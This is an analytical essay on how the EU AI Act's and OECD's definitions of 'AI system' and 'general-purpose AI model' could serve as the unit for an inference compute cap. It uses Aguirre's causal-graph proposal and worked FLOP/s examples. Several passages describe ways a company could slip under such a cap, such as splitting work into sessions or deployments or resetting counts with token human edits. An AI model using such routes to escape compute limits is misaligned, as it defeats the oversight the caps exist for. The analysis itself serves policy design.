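# EU AI Act and OECD definitions of AI models and systems as the unit for an inference compute cap

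## Models, systems and inference caps: the definitions needed

An inference cap is a legal limit on how fast one AI system may compute while running. Applying such a limit requires deciding what counts as one system, which is harder than it looks. A lawyer in Europe would look first to the AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, which entered into force on 1 August 2024. It defines an "AI system" and a "general-purpose AI model" separately and attaches different duties to each. The first definition closely follows one by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body whose recommendations are not binding but have shaped a good deal of AI legislation. These definitions were written to set the scope of a product-safety law or a set of policy principles, not to identify a unit whose computation an inspector could add up.

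In a simple example, one company trains a large language model and stores it as a file of weights, the numbers that training has adjusted. It then builds a public chatbot on those weights. A second company licenses the same weights and builds a recruitment tool that reads job applications and ranks the applicants. Under the AI Act, the chatbot and the recruitment tool are two AI systems, and the one model they share is not itself a system.

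### Training, inference and the rate of computation

Training sets a model's weights by running the model on data, measuring how far its outputs are from the target, adjusting the weights slightly and repeating this an enormous number of times. Inference is running the trained model to produce outputs, normally without changing the weights. Engineers measure the compute used for both in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic on numbers such as 0.37. Article 3(67) of the EU AI Act defines a floating-point operation broadly, as "any mathematical operation or assignment" involving such numbers.

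FLOP is a number of floating-point operations, and FLOP/s is the number performed per second. The European Commission describes the Act's threshold for a general-purpose model "with systemic risk" as 10^25 FLOP used for training, which is a total. A single chip that performs 10^15 FLOP/s would take about 317 years to reach that total, while 10,000 such chips would take less than twelve days. A limit on total operations applies equally to both cases, but a limit on operations per second can distinguish them. Article 3 of the Act does not define a rate.

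The choice of unit matters because the inference rate depends on which computation is counted. Running a language model takes roughly two operations per weight for each token (a word or piece of a word) that it processes. If the model in the example has 100 billion weights, it uses about 2 × 10^11 FLOP per token. A chatbot that handles a million tokens per second across all its users then runs at 2 × 10^17 FLOP/s, and the recruitment tool, at 10,000 tokens per second, runs at 2 × 10^15 FLOP/s. One person's conversation with the chatbot, at 50 tokens per second, uses 10^13 FLOP/s, while a stored file of weights performs no computation. A hypothetical cap of 10^16 FLOP/s would therefore prohibit the chatbot if it applied to the chatbot as a whole, but would permit every conversation if it applied to each one separately.

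In *Keep the Future Human*, the physicist Anthony Aguirre proposes a cap on inference compute alongside a hard cap on the computation that goes into a neural network. The aim is to prevent runaway superintelligence. A limit on training alone would not be enough, because the owner of a finished model could still run it faster or in more copies. Aguirre applies the inference cap to "an AI system (of connected neural networks and other software)", which covers more than a single model but doesn't specify how closely the parts must be connected.

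### The OECD definition and the AI Act's version of it

The OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence*, adopted on 22 May 2019, was the first intergovernmental standard on AI. According to the OECD's *What is AI?*, member countries decided from the outset to define an "AI system" rather than "AI", because a system is more tangible and easier to act on in policy. They revised the definition on 8 November 2023. A May 2024 revision of the Recommendation dealt with other matters, such as misinformation and the safe shutdown of systems. The OECD printed the old and new wording together when it explained the 2023 update, and the differences are easiest to see by comparing each element alongside the AI Act's definition.

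| Element | OECD, 2019 | OECD, 2023 | EU AI Act, Article 3(1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kind of thing | machine-based system | machine-based system | machine-based system |
| Objectives | human-defined | explicit or implicit | explicit or implicit |
| What it does | makes its outputs (no mention of input) | "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs" | same words as OECD 2023 |
| Outputs | predictions, recommendations, decisions | the same, plus content | the same, plus content |
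| What it influences | real or virtual environments | physical or virtual environments | physical or virtual environments |
| Autonomy | "designed to operate with varying levels" of it | different systems "vary in their levels" of it | "designed to operate with varying levels" of it |
| Adaptiveness after deployment | not mentioned | different systems vary in it | a system "may exhibit" it |

Two of the 2023 changes, on objectives and on content, bear directly on systems like the chatbot. A chatbot's objectives aren't programmed line by line but acquired partly by imitating human text and partly from human feedback, so "human-defined" no longer fitted. The OECD added "content" to make clear that the definition covers systems that generate text, images or video. In the other changes, it added the words on input to stress the role of rules and data, whether people or machines supply them. It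 replaced "real" with "physical" because virtual environments are also real, in the sense that they accept actions and return inputs. It added adaptiveness because some systems keep evolving after deployment, such as a recommender that adjusts to one person's preferences.

The only real difference between the current OECD text and the Act is in the autonomy row. The OECD dropped "operate with varying levels" because a reader might take it to describe a single system whose autonomy changes over time, which was not the intended meaning. The EU legislators kept the phrase in the definition itself, whereas the OECD has a separate sentence comparing different systems. The Act's wording makes it natural to regard a chatbot that gains the power to act without approval as the same system at a higher level of autonomy. This is a small point, but it bears on when a changed system counts as the same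 system, and little else in Article 3(1) does.

The two texts otherwise match, which was intentional. The OECD wanted its update to support alignment with lawmaking in the European Union and Japan, and the Act's final text then moved closer to the OECD's wording. In *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026) call this a bidirectional feedback loop.

Engineers use "inference" to mean running a trained model, but the OECD uses "infers" more broadly. According to its March 2024 explanatory memorandum on the definition, "infer how to generate outputs" also refers to the build phase, in which developers derive a model from data (OECD, 2024). A cap on inference therefore needs its own definition of the term, because a cap that used the verb from Article 3(1) to describe the activity it limits might also cover training.

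### General-purpose models and the systems built on them

Article 3(63) defines a general-purpose AI model as "an AI model" that meets further conditions. The model must display "significant generality" and be able to perform a wide range of distinct tasks competently, and developers must be able to integrate it into a variety of downstream systems or applications. The definition applies regardless of how the model is placed on the market. It mentions training on large amounts of data with self-supervision (learning by predicting parts of the data from other parts) as a typical case but does not require it. The definition excludes models that a developer uses only for research, development or prototyping before placing them on the market.

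Article 3(66) defines a general-purpose AI system as an AI system that is based on a general-purpose AI model and has "the capability to serve a variety of purposes", whether people use it directly or build it into other AI systems.

The EU AI Act distinguishes models from systems most clearly in its recitals, the numbered explanations at the front of an EU law that guide its interpretation but create no duties themselves. Under *Recital 97*, models are essential components of AI systems but "do not constitute AI systems on their own". They need further components, "such as for example a user interface". So a file of weights becomes part of an AI system when a company adds a chat window and the supporting software. The same recital lists the ways a company may place a model on the market, including direct download and access through an application programming interface (API), a connection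 through which a customer's software sends requests to the model. The law treats both as ways of marketing the same model, but with an API the company's machines can do the computing, whereas with a download the customer has to find its own.

The EU AI Act's rules for models still apply when a model is built into a system. If a company puts its own model into its own chatbot and offers the chatbot to the public, the model also counts as placed on the market, and the duties for models and for systems both apply. There is an exception for a company that uses its own model for purely internal processes, provided that those processes are not essential to a product or service for third parties and do not affect people's rights. The exception does not cover models with systemic risk.

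According to the European Commission's *Recital 100* page, a system counts as general-purpose when integrating the model gives it the capability to serve a variety of purposes. The chatbot qualifies. The recruitment tool does not if its software accepts only job applications and returns only rankings, however versatile the model is. If the second company included an open text box through which recruiters could ask the model for anything, the tool might qualify with the same weights.

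Recital 100 also allows a general-purpose AI system to become part of another AI system. If the second company had built its tool on the finished chatbot instead of the bare weights, the chatbot would be a system inside a system. Sun and colleagues also allow this nesting in their proposed definitions. Nesting causes no problem when deciding whether a law applies, but it makes systems harder to count.

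### The missing definition of an AI model

Article 3 of the Act has contained 70 numbered definitions since the 2026 amendment, but none of "AI model". The Act defines "general-purpose AI model" and leaves the broader term to its ordinary meaning. Models are also defined less often than systems in the wider literature. Sun and colleagues reviewed 896 academic papers and more than 80 regulatory, standards and policy documents, and found 83 definitions of AI systems and related terms, compared with 43 of models.

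The OECD does not fill the gap, because its Recommendation defines five terms and "model" is not one of them. Two of the five definitions mention models. One refers to them as things that people build or adapt during a system's lifecycle, and the other lists them as a kind of "AI knowledge" alongside data, code and algorithms. The memorandum goes further and describes an AI model as "a core component of an AI system" that makes inferences from inputs, and describes systems as typically built from one or more models. The OECD also acknowledges there that the word is interpreted in different ways.

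The OECD has changed what it means by a "model". According to Sun and colleagues, a 2019 OECD report described a model as an "actionable representation" of a system's environment, something like a map that other parts of the system consult. A separate "operational logic" turned inputs into outputs. In 2022 the OECD merged the two under the name "AI model", and by 2024 the term also covered the input-output function that makes the decisions. Weights that answer questions and rank applicants fit the 2024 sense far better than the 2019 one. This looseness did little damage in a non-binding text, where the OECD deliberately left liability and responsibility to national law, but it matters more in a statute that assigns duties.

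The OECD distinguishes the model, as a part, from the system, as the whole, but gives no exact test for where the model ends. One system may contain several models, and one model may be used in several systems, as the weights in the example are, so neither the number of models nor the number of systems can be worked out from the other.

Sun and colleagues propose a sharper line between model and system for current neural networks. They define a model as the trained parameters and their architecture, and a system as one or more models, an interface for inputs and outputs, and the configuration that connects these with any other components. In the example, the weights are the model, while the chatbot's standing instructions and any database it searches belong to the system. The user's question and the activations, which are the intermediate results computed from it, belong to neither, because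 they are data passing through the system and not part of its configuration. The proposal is clear and easy to apply, but it exposes a difficulty for an inference cap. Definitions of this sort describe a system's components, whereas a cap would count the operations that produce activations.

### How models entered the Act

The Commission's April 2021 proposal had no chapter on general-purpose models. It sorted AI systems into risk classes, and according to Aspen Digital, the framework depended on each system's intended purpose. That approach works well for a recruitment tool, whose purpose is easy to identify, but badly for a chatbot and even worse for model weights alone.

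OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and by January it had an estimated 100 million monthly users. *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act* (Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter, 2024) describes how the Act's treatment of general-purpose AI changed after that. In June 2023 the European Parliament adopted a text that defined both a "foundation model" (a large model that developers can adapt to many tasks) and a general-purpose AI system. General-purpose AI became one of the most disputed points in that autumn's negotiations with the Commission and the member states, which ended in a political deal on 8 December. The final text covers general-purpose models and systems built on them, with no separate category for foundation models or generative AI.

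Researchers at the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's in-house science service, had compared the competing terms before that deal. Fernandez Llorca, Gomez and colleagues (2024) distinguished "model" from "system" and concluded that a definition of foundation models should rest on general-purpose capabilities, assessed by standardised evaluation methods. They also argued that a definition of AI systems that lists "content" among the outputs already covers generative AI. The final Act is consistent with much of this. Article 3(63) defines a general-purpose AI model by its generality and competence across tasks, although it contains no standardised evaluation.

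The legislators had practical reasons for treating models separately from systems. A risk class based on purpose cannot be applied to a model with no fixed purpose. The Parliament also wanted to cover the whole value chain, so that the developer of the weights would test and document them early, whatever others later built with them. Recital 97 gives legal certainty as another reason. The European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025) summarises the result as a law that regulates systems by the risks they pose and models by their capabilities, neither of which has to do with speed of operation.

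The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force on 27 July 2026 and amends the Act again. In Article 3, it changes only one existing definition, that of a "safety component", and adds two for small and mid-sized companies. The 2024 wording of points 1, 63, 66 and 67, which define AI systems, general-purpose models, general-purpose systems and floating-point operations, is still the law.

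## Deciding what an inference cap must count

The capped unit is the thing whose computation an inspector adds up and compares with the limit. It is easier to judge whether the legal definitions suit this role after working out what a cap must count. In the most fully worked-out proposal, published in March 2025, Aguirre is careful about how to trace computation but much less careful about what the capped unit is.

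### Aguirre's limits, converted into chips

Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* proposes that countries hosting AI systems impose two hard limits. One would cap the total computation going into any AI model output at 10^27 FLOP, and the other would cap the compute rate of outputs at 10^20 FLOP/s. Governments could adjust both figures later. Reporting would be required above lower thresholds of 10^25 FLOP and 10^18 FLOP/s. The reports would begin as good-faith quarterly estimates and eventually become cryptographically attested figures attached to each output.

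A note in the same chapter equates the reporting rate, 10^18 FLOP/s, with about 1,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips running inference, or about 100 of the newer B200s, which would cost roughly $5 million. The capped rate is a hundred times higher, or about 100,000 H100s or 10,000 B200s. A cluster running at the reporting rate reaches the reporting total in 10^7 seconds, or about 116 days, and one running at the capped rate reaches the capped total in the same time. The example chatbot, at 2 × 10^17 FLOP/s, runs at a fifth of the reporting rate.

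The conversion treats one B200 as ten H100s, but that ratio compares the B200's speed on 4-bit numbers, about 10^16 operations per second, with the H100's speed on 16-bit numbers, 10^15. On 16-bit numbers, the B200 is little more than twice as fast as the H100. A cap in FLOP/s that does not specify the precision of the numbers could therefore be several times looser or tighter than its drafter intended. The AI Act's definition of a floating-point operation does not specify a precision.

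In Aguirre's scheme, the cap on training keeps AI from being too powerful, and the cap on operation keeps it from running too quickly. Toby Ord's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) suggests that these purposes are harder to separate. A model trained with 10^24 FLOP might, with 10,000 times as much inference, perform like one trained with 10^27. This effect has limits, since a model at the level of GPT-4 might waste most of a 100,000-fold increase. But if extra inference improves results, safety depends on how much computation goes into one connected piece of work, and a cap should measure something close to that.

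### Tracing the computation behind an output

Aguirre's accounting starts from a single output, such as one answer from the chatbot. The output's "compute causal graph" contains every digital computation that could have changed it, including preparing the training data, training the model, preparing the input and running the model. If another AI produced some of the input, the computation behind that input counts too, and so on backwards. The tracing stops where a human "has provided a significant change to the input". An earlier computation with a possible physical path to the output counts unless there is a clear reason to think the output is independent of it.

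*Keep the Future Human* then defines three quantities in its appendixes:

- Training Compute is the total in the causal graph of a neural network. Fine-tuning adds to it, and a small model trained on a larger model's outputs also carries the larger model's training. Trial models that people discard on their own judgment do not count.
- Output Compute is the total in the causal graph of one output, including the Training Compute of every network involved.
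- Inference Compute Rate is the change in Output Compute from one output to the next, divided by the time between them.

If C(n) is the Output Compute of the nth output and t(n) is the time at which it appears, the rate is

(C(n) − C(n−1)) / (t(n) − t(n−1)).

If the outputs are successive tokens in one conversation with the chatbot, the model's Training Compute is part of both C(n) and C(n−1), so it cancels out. That leaves only the compute used to run the model, at the same 10^13 FLOP/s as before.

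Training compute counts toward the 10^27 FLOP cap on totals. A model trained with 9 × 10^26 FLOP therefore has only 10^26 left for everything else that goes into any one output, which is less than twelve days of work at the capped rate. An AI that keeps building on its own earlier outputs uses up this allowance until a human changes the input. The cap on totals therefore limits how long an AI can work alone as well as how much training it can have.

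This makes the count depend heavily on the human cut-off, and Aguirre does not say how large a "significant change" is. An engineer's rewrite of an AI's plan presumably counts, clicking "approve" presumably doesn't because the input stays the same, and correcting one sentence might or might not. A company could hire people to make small edits at regular intervals and restart the count each time.

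The formula can also count computation done before the interval it measures, a flaw that would matter in a statute. If a user pastes in a paragraph written by another company's model, and that model took 10^25 FLOP to train, the causal graph of the next answer includes that training. If that answer arrives ten seconds after the previous one, the formula gives 10^24 FLOP/s, or 10,000 times the cap, for an ordinary reply. Aguirre also describes the rate as "the compute used to produce the next output", which suggests that only new computation should count. A cap should explicitly count only operations performed during the interval it measures.

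### Outputs, models, systems and clusters

Aguirre applies the limits to different things in different passages. Because the chatbot and the recruitment tool share weights, the compute total depends on which passage's wording is used.

| Wording in *Keep the Future Human* | Where it appears | What it adds up in the example |
|---|---|---|
| "AI model outputs" | the two hard limits | computation behind one series of outputs, perhaps a single conversation |
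| "any model" | the table of risk tiers, which prohibits models above 10^27 FLOP or 10^20 FLOP/s | the chatbot and the recruitment tool together, because they run the same weights |
| "AI system (of connected neural networks and other software)" | the general case for a cap | the chatbot alone, or the recruitment tool alone |
| a cluster with high-speed connections, capable of 10^18 FLOP/s | the example of how to carry out the plan | everything the chips could do, whatever they are running |

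The cluster in the last row is a unit of enforcement, not strictly a capped unit. Chips in such a cluster could keep computing only with regular permission from a remote "governor", by default the company that sold them. Aguirre also suggests a "speed limit" on each model's outputs, which hardware could enforce by restricting which chips can connect to one another.

Every row of the table would give about the same number for one enormous AI that occupied a whole cluster and pursued only one task. The numbers differ when many users share a cluster, when two products share a model, or when one system runs across several clusters. Those are ordinary commercial arrangements, so a court would have to choose among the readings, though the choice may not matter much for an essay on policy.

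### Unrelated users on one cluster

A session is one continuous exchange between a served model and one user or task, with its own context. Suppose the chatbot's million tokens per second come from 20,000 sessions at 50 tokens per second each. A tax question in one session does not affect a poem in another, so the poem's causal graph should exclude the tax question, and the rate measured from that graph should be one session's 50 tokens per second.

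However, Aguirre also gives a practical approximation in which the Inference Compute Rate of a network doing inference at a steady rate is roughly the total speed of the cluster that runs it. This gives at least 2 × 10^17 FLOP/s, or 20,000 times the figure for one session. The result is higher if the chips are partly idle, because the cluster's total speed includes unused capacity.

The approximation works when a whole cluster serves one task. For a public chatbot, it turns a limit on an AI's speed into a limit on how many customers a company can have. Ten million sessions like these would reach 10^20 FLOP/s even if none of them were unusual.

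The causal graph doesn't separate users perfectly either. Servers handle many requests together in batches, and with much current software the batch size affects the order in which a chip adds numbers. This changes the rounding and occasionally a word in the answer, so the stranger's tax question could, in principle, have altered the poem. Aguirre's rule is to count a computation unless there is clear reason to think it independent, so an inspector could use it to count every request in the batch. A statute would need to specify that effects through rounding, timing or shared queues are not connections.

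Shared preparation, by contrast, can cause overcounting. A provider can process the chatbot's standing instructions once, store the intermediate results and reuse them in every session. That computation belongs to the causal graph of every session, so adding up the graphs would count it 20,000 times. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) found that large providers report stored and freshly processed tokens separately, so the records needed to correct for this already exist.

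### Tokens, answers and finished projects

Aguirre's formula measures from one output to the next but doesn't define an output, which could be a token, an answer or a finished project. The choice hardly matters for one session that produces text steadily. Generating 500 tokens in ten seconds takes 10^14 FLOP, which is again 10^13 FLOP/s. The choice matters much more when the work is uneven or runs in parallel.

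If each token is an output, a long input produces a spike in the measured rate. A user might submit a report of 100,000 tokens, which the model must process before producing the first token of its answer. That processing uses about 2 × 10^16 FLOP. If it takes two seconds, the rate for the first token is 10^16 FLOP/s, a thousand times the rate for the second token. If each answer is an output, the interval between outputs includes the time the user spends reading and typing, so a slow reader lowers the measured rate.

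Measuring compute by larger outputs includes coordinated agents, which are several running copies of one or more models that exchange outputs while working on a shared task. Suppose that 1,000 agents, each running at 10^13 FLOP/s, spend a day writing one piece of software. The rate is 10^13 FLOP/s for each agent when measured by tokens, but 10^16 FLOP/s when measured by the finished software, which depends on all of them. However, measuring by the finished software also averages compute over the whole day, so a system that ran at 10^20 FLOP/s for one hour and then stood idle for 23 would average about 4 × 10^18 FLOP/s, far below the cap.

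A fixed time window would avoid most of these problems. The law would set a period, such as one second or one minute, and the cap would count the operations the unit performs in that period. Outputs would still help to show which computations belong together, but they would no longer determine the period.

### Compute-graph thresholds

Before Aguirre, David A. Dalrymple, who posts as davidad, proposed limits based on tracing computation backwards. Dalrymple's post, listed on the Alignment Forum's *Compute Governance* page, suggests a set of rules for training runs with thresholds on "compute graph size". Above a "Frontier" threshold, state or international inspectors would have to oversee the run while it happens. Above a higher "Horizon" threshold, the rules would forbid the run by default. Dalrymple gives no figure for either threshold.

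The count includes base models and any models that generated training data. If developers make model Z by fine-tuning model Y, which they made by fine-tuning model X, all three training runs count towards Z. Unlike Aguirre, Dalrymple stops the tracing at a date. Developers can stop once they prove that every input is either random or older than September 2021. An inspector can check a date more easily than the significance of an edit, and developers can't restart the count by having someone make edits. The drawback is that developers would have to trace almost all recent data.

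Dalrymple also adjusts for precision. One multiplication of 8-bit numbers counts as one "standard FLOP", a 4-bit multiplication as 0.7 and a 16-bit multiplication as 1.2. With those weights, a B200 working on 4-bit numbers counts as about six H100s working on 16-bit numbers, instead of ten. The weights are only suggestions, but a cap on inference needs some similar adjustment for precision.

Compute graph size itself cannot serve as an inference cap because it does not account for time. The same operations produce a graph of the same size whether they take a day or a year.

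### Other proposals to limit inference

Few published proposals limit inference. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international AI agreements and finds a strict limit in FLOP/s in only two. Aguirre sets the limit at 10^20, and *A Narrow Path* (Miotti et al., 2025), a plan to prevent anyone from developing superintelligence for 20 years, sets it at 10^19. The lower limit equals about 10,000 H100s by Aguirre's conversion. Each plan also requires a licence starting at one hundredth of its limit. Even these two may not limit inference specifically, because Koopmanschap and Barten classify the figures as limits on "processing speed", which could mean a cluster's capacity as well as the running of a model.

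In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues propose prohibiting training above 10^24 FLOP but letting people keep using existing models, because controls on inference "would require more invasive measures". They accept that those controls would become necessary once someone had trained a system that could cause a catastrophe just by running. Their plan would also limit concentrations of chips outside monitored facilities to the equivalent of 16 H100s, or about 1.6 × 10^16 FLOP/s, but this limit determines which chips inspectors watch, not how fast a system may run.

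Some proposals count the total amount of inference. *AI Cap-and-Trade* (2026) would give each company a tradable yearly allowance of inference operations (FLOP) to reward efficiency. Companies are easy to identify, but one could use its whole allowance in a day, at 365 times the average rate the allowance permits. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) considers making cloud providers track inference that exceeds a threshold set above the computation used to train the model. This would monitor inference without capping it, and would be more intrusive than watching for large training runs, because the provider would have to learn something about what the computation was for.

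Existing law offers little guidance on what to count. Ansari found that none of the AI Act's compute threshold, a since-revoked US executive order and Britain's emerging code for frontier AI covers inference. *Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute*, by the law firm Fenwick, explains that the US order did require reports on single data centres with fast internal networks and a theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations per second. Aguirre's cap uses the same number, but the order's figure measured a data centre's capacity, whether or not anyone was using it.

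### Four tests for a capped unit

An inference cap must apply to a unit whose operations an inspector can count. According to Ansari, large providers already record the tokens in each request and limit usage by organisation, user or access key. Anthropic, for instance, allows some customers up to 10 million input tokens per minute, which would take about 3 × 10^16 FLOP/s on a model with 100 billion weights. A provider that knows its model can convert tokens into operations, but it cannot count the operations in a full causal graph, because part of that graph lies in other companies' past computations.

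The unit also needs a party that the law can order to slow it down and penalise for not doing so. A company is such a party, and a data centre has an operator, but a causal graph that runs through four companies may have no one who controls all of it.

The unit must be defined so that splitting up the work does not reduce the compute counted against the cap. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah et al., 2025) points out that developers could get around a limit on individual chips by splitting a large training run into many small ones. Inference is even easier to split. If the unit is a session, 1,000 coordinated agents count as 1,000 units, each far below the limit. If it is a customer account, one customer can open several and divide the work among them.

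Finally, the unit must not combine the computation of unrelated users. A cap on their total restricts popular services regardless of how much computation any one task receives, and a provider can comply without improving safety by moving half its customers to another cluster.

The last two requirements are hard to satisfy together, because a unit large enough to be hard to split also includes unrelated people. The comparison below covers the units in the proposals above and the sessions and accounts that providers already track.

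| Capped unit | Can an inspector count it? | Is there an answerable party? | Does it survive splitting? | Does it keep unrelated users apart? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Session | yes | yes | no | yes |
| Customer account | yes | yes | no | not if the customer serves the public |
| Serving cluster | yes | yes | no, work can spread over several | no |
| Company | yes | yes | partly, unless it can use subsidiaries | no |
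| Compute causal graph | no | not always | yes | yes, if rounding and timing don't count |

The causal graph does best on the two hardest requirements, and a cap on rate needs only part of it. Such a cap can leave out training and earlier outputs, which make the graph almost impossible to measure, because they are not part of what is running now. The inspector then has to find out which computations running at the same time feed into one another. Providers' logs record which customer sent each request, but often not whether two requests serve the same task.

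## Using the "AI system" as the capped unit

The AI Act's definition of "AI system", the obvious legal unit for a cap on how fast AI may run, does not settle which computation to count. Aguirre, the OECD and the AI Act all use the term, and a short clause could say that no AI system may exceed 10^16 FLOP/s while running, with the term defined by Article 3(1). But an inspector applying that clause to the chatbot could not tell from Article 3(1) whether to add up the computation in one session, one data centre or the whole service, and the largest of those totals is 20,000 times the smallest.

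### What the seven elements decide

The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) is the fullest official reading of Article 3(1). The Commission approved a draft on 6 February 2025, four days after the definition began to apply, and the final text dates from 29 July. The guidelines are not binding, since only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively. They divide the definition into seven elements.

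The "machine-based" element comes closest to computation. The Commission takes "machine" to include software as well as hardware such as processors, memory and networking units. On this reading, the chips that run the chatbot are part of the system. However, two systems can share the same chips, and the guidelines give no rule for dividing the chips between them. The element also covers quantum computers and biological systems that provide computing capacity, whose operations do not convert easily into FLOP.

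Autonomy requires only "some degree of independence". A system that waits for a person's input still qualifies if it then generates the output by itself, so the chatbot meets this requirement, and so would any single session. Adaptiveness is optional because the Act says only that a system "may" exhibit it.

Neither a system's objectives nor its intended purpose gives an inspector a way to count systems. The Commission distinguishes the two: objectives are internal and concern the tasks the system performs, while the provider sets the intended purpose. In the Commission's example, a corporate assistant has the objective of answering questions about a set of documents accurately, while its intended purpose might be to help a certain department with its work. Counting one system per objective fails because the definition uses "objectives" in the plural, so one system can have several, and two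 separate systems can share the same one.

The OECD uses "infer" for both building and running a model, while the European Commission reads the phrase "infers, how to generate outputs" as referring to the building phase. The Commission also accepts that an element of the definition may be present in one phase of a system's life and absent in another. A system can therefore count as an AI system because of how its developers built it, even if nobody is running it.

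The last two elements concern outputs and their influence on an environment. The Commission sorts outputs into predictions, content, recommendations and decisions. A recruitment system's hiring suggestions are recommendations if people evaluate them, and decisions if the employer applies them automatically. These categories do not establish which outputs, or how many, come from the same system.

The guidelines also exclude some software from the definition, which would affect what a cap covers. They exclude weather simulations that use machine learning to approximate cloud physics, so a forecasting centre could run them at any speed. They also exclude chess programs that search through possible moves and score positions by fixed rules. The OECD's definition is almost the same, yet the OECD uses the chess computer Deep Blue to illustrate how a hand-built AI system reasons. Two countries could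 therefore copy the shared definition into their caps and still disagree about which machines it covers. If the chatbot calls an excluded chess program as a tool, the program's operations might also count as part of the chatbot's, even though the program is not an AI system on its own.

The seven elements help to decide whether something is an AI system, but not how many systems there are. The Commission tells readers to examine the architecture and functionality of "a given system", which assumes they already know where that system begins and ends. Similarly, a definition of "vehicle" can cover a lorry and its trailer without settling whether they are one vehicle or two.

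This gap has caused little trouble so far because most AI systems carry no duties under the Act. The European Commission's FAQ puts the unregulated share at 85%, an estimate from the time of the original proposal. Conventus Law's *EU – Guidance On "AI systems"*, written by lawyers at Linklaters, says the guidelines leave plenty of grey area but calls the question "largely academic" outside the heavily regulated uses. Under a cap, the question would matter to any company near the limit, because the company would gain from having two systems instead of one.

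### Products and running instances

The EU AI Act is largely a product law. Recital 9 ties its rules for high-risk systems to the EU's general product legislation, and many of its duties depend on events in a product's commercial life. Article 3 defines "placing on the market" as the first time someone makes a system available in the EU, and "putting into service" as its supply for first use. Some duties, such as monitoring the product and correcting faults, continue afterwards, but they still concern the product. A rate limit needs an instance, meaning a copy of the software loaded onto chips and processing input, because a product that nobody is running has no rate to limit.

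EU product law distinguishes a type of product from the individual items of that type. The Blue Guide, the Commission's main guide to these rules, is not binding but is "key to interpreting and understanding" them, according to the accountancy body ICAEW (2022). EDANA's *The Implementation of the General Product Safety Regulation* (2026), which the trade association wrote for makers of nonwoven fabrics, includes a passage from the Blue Guide explaining that "making available" refers to each individual product and not to a type. This is easy to apply to packets of wipes, but a chatbot on a website has no separate items to count.

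The European Union drew a similar distinction for AI in the Digital Omnibus. The amendment clarifies a grace period that the AI Act gave older high-risk systems, and recital 39 applies it to a whole "type and model" once a company has lawfully marketed at least one "individual unit". ("Model" here has its everyday sense, as in a model of car.) So EU law has a term for a single copy of an AI system, which a cap could borrow. But the recital does not define an individual unit of an online service, which could be an installed copy, one customer's access or the entire service.

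The choice between type and unit greatly changes how much compute the cap allows. Suppose the second company sells its recruitment tool to 500 employers, and each runs its own copy at an average of 20 tokens per second. Each copy then runs at 4 × 10^12 FLOP/s, for a combined 2 × 10^15. If the hypothetical cap of 10^16 FLOP/s applies to the type, the tool exceeds it when the company signs up its 2,501st employer, even though no copy runs any faster. If the cap applies to each unit, each of the 500 copies may run at 10^16 FLOP/s, for a combined 5 × 10^18.

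An AI system probably remains the same system under the Act when it is made faster. The Act defines a "substantial modification" as a change that the provider did not plan for in its initial assessment and that affects either the system's compliance with the high-risk requirements or its intended purpose. Adding chips so that the same software runs ten times faster need not affect either. This suits a cap, because an inspector must be able to find that the same system was within the limit one day and over it the next.

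### One chatbot and 20,000 conversations

For the public chatbot, a court could take "the system" to be the service, the deployment or the session.

The service reading has the most support in existing law. The company offers one chatbot under one name, and the Commission's own examples of AI systems, such as spam filters and diagnostic devices, are products or kinds of product. Nothing in the guidelines suggests that opening a chat window creates a new product. But the whole service runs at 2 × 10^17 FLOP/s, 20 times the hypothetical cap. To comply without slowing each conversation, the company could serve only 1,000 of its 20,000 simultaneous sessions, even if all of them were for ordinary uses such as tax questions and poems.

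A deployment is a particular installation of the software on particular machines. The Commission counts hardware as part of the "machine", which supports this reading because the same software on a different cluster is arguably a different machine. The reading also matches how companies operate when they give a bank its own copy or serve each region from a local data centre. If the chatbot company divides its service into 25 deployments with 800 sessions each, every deployment runs at 8 × 10^15 FLOP/s, which is within the cap. The split doesn't change any of the conversations, and nothing prevents the company from later using all 25 deployments on one task.

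The argument for counting each session as a system follows the definition more literally. Each session is machine-based, works with some independence, has objectives, and generates outputs from "the input it receives". A stranger's tax question is not input to the session that writes a poem. But Sun and colleagues do not count a user's input or the intermediate results as part of the system. Without them, two sessions consist of the same weights, interface and configuration, so they look like two uses of one system.

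That reply becomes weaker as products become more personalized. A provider might train a small "adapter", a set of extra weights attached to the main model, for each customer. Sun and colleagues count adapters as part of the model, so two customers with different adapters might be using two models and therefore two systems. They do not settle when a modification creates a new model, so a provider could reasonably argue for thousands of separate allowances.

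| Reading of "the system" | Rate in the example | Can an inspector count it? | Is there an answerable party? | Does it survive splitting? | Does it keep unrelated users apart? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Service | 2 × 10^17 FLOP/s | yes, if the provider runs it | yes | partly, unless the provider launches more services | no |
| Deployment (one of 25) | 8 × 10^15 FLOP/s | yes | yes | no | only if it serves one customer |
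| Session | 10^13 FLOP/s | yes | yes | no | yes |

A court with only the present definition would probably treat the service as the AI system, because the service is what the company puts on the market. This reading also makes the cap restrict the service's popularity most directly.

### Systems inside systems

Recital 100 of the AI Act allows one AI system to form part of another, so the same operation can count towards several caps. Suppose the second company builds its recruitment tool on the finished chatbot, and a software firm then includes that tool in a larger package for personnel departments. The tool's 10,000 tokens per second use 2 × 10^15 FLOP/s on the chatbot company's chips. Those operations count towards the totals for the chatbot, the recruitment tool and the package.

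The inspector can count an operation three times without error, because each total is compared with its own limit, but it is hard to decide who has to slow down. If the chatbot reaches its cap and starts refusing requests, the recruitment tool loses service even though it is using only a fifth of its own allowance. The recruitment company may also be unable to calculate its own rate, because it can see how many tokens it buys but may not know how many operations the chatbot company's model performs for each one.

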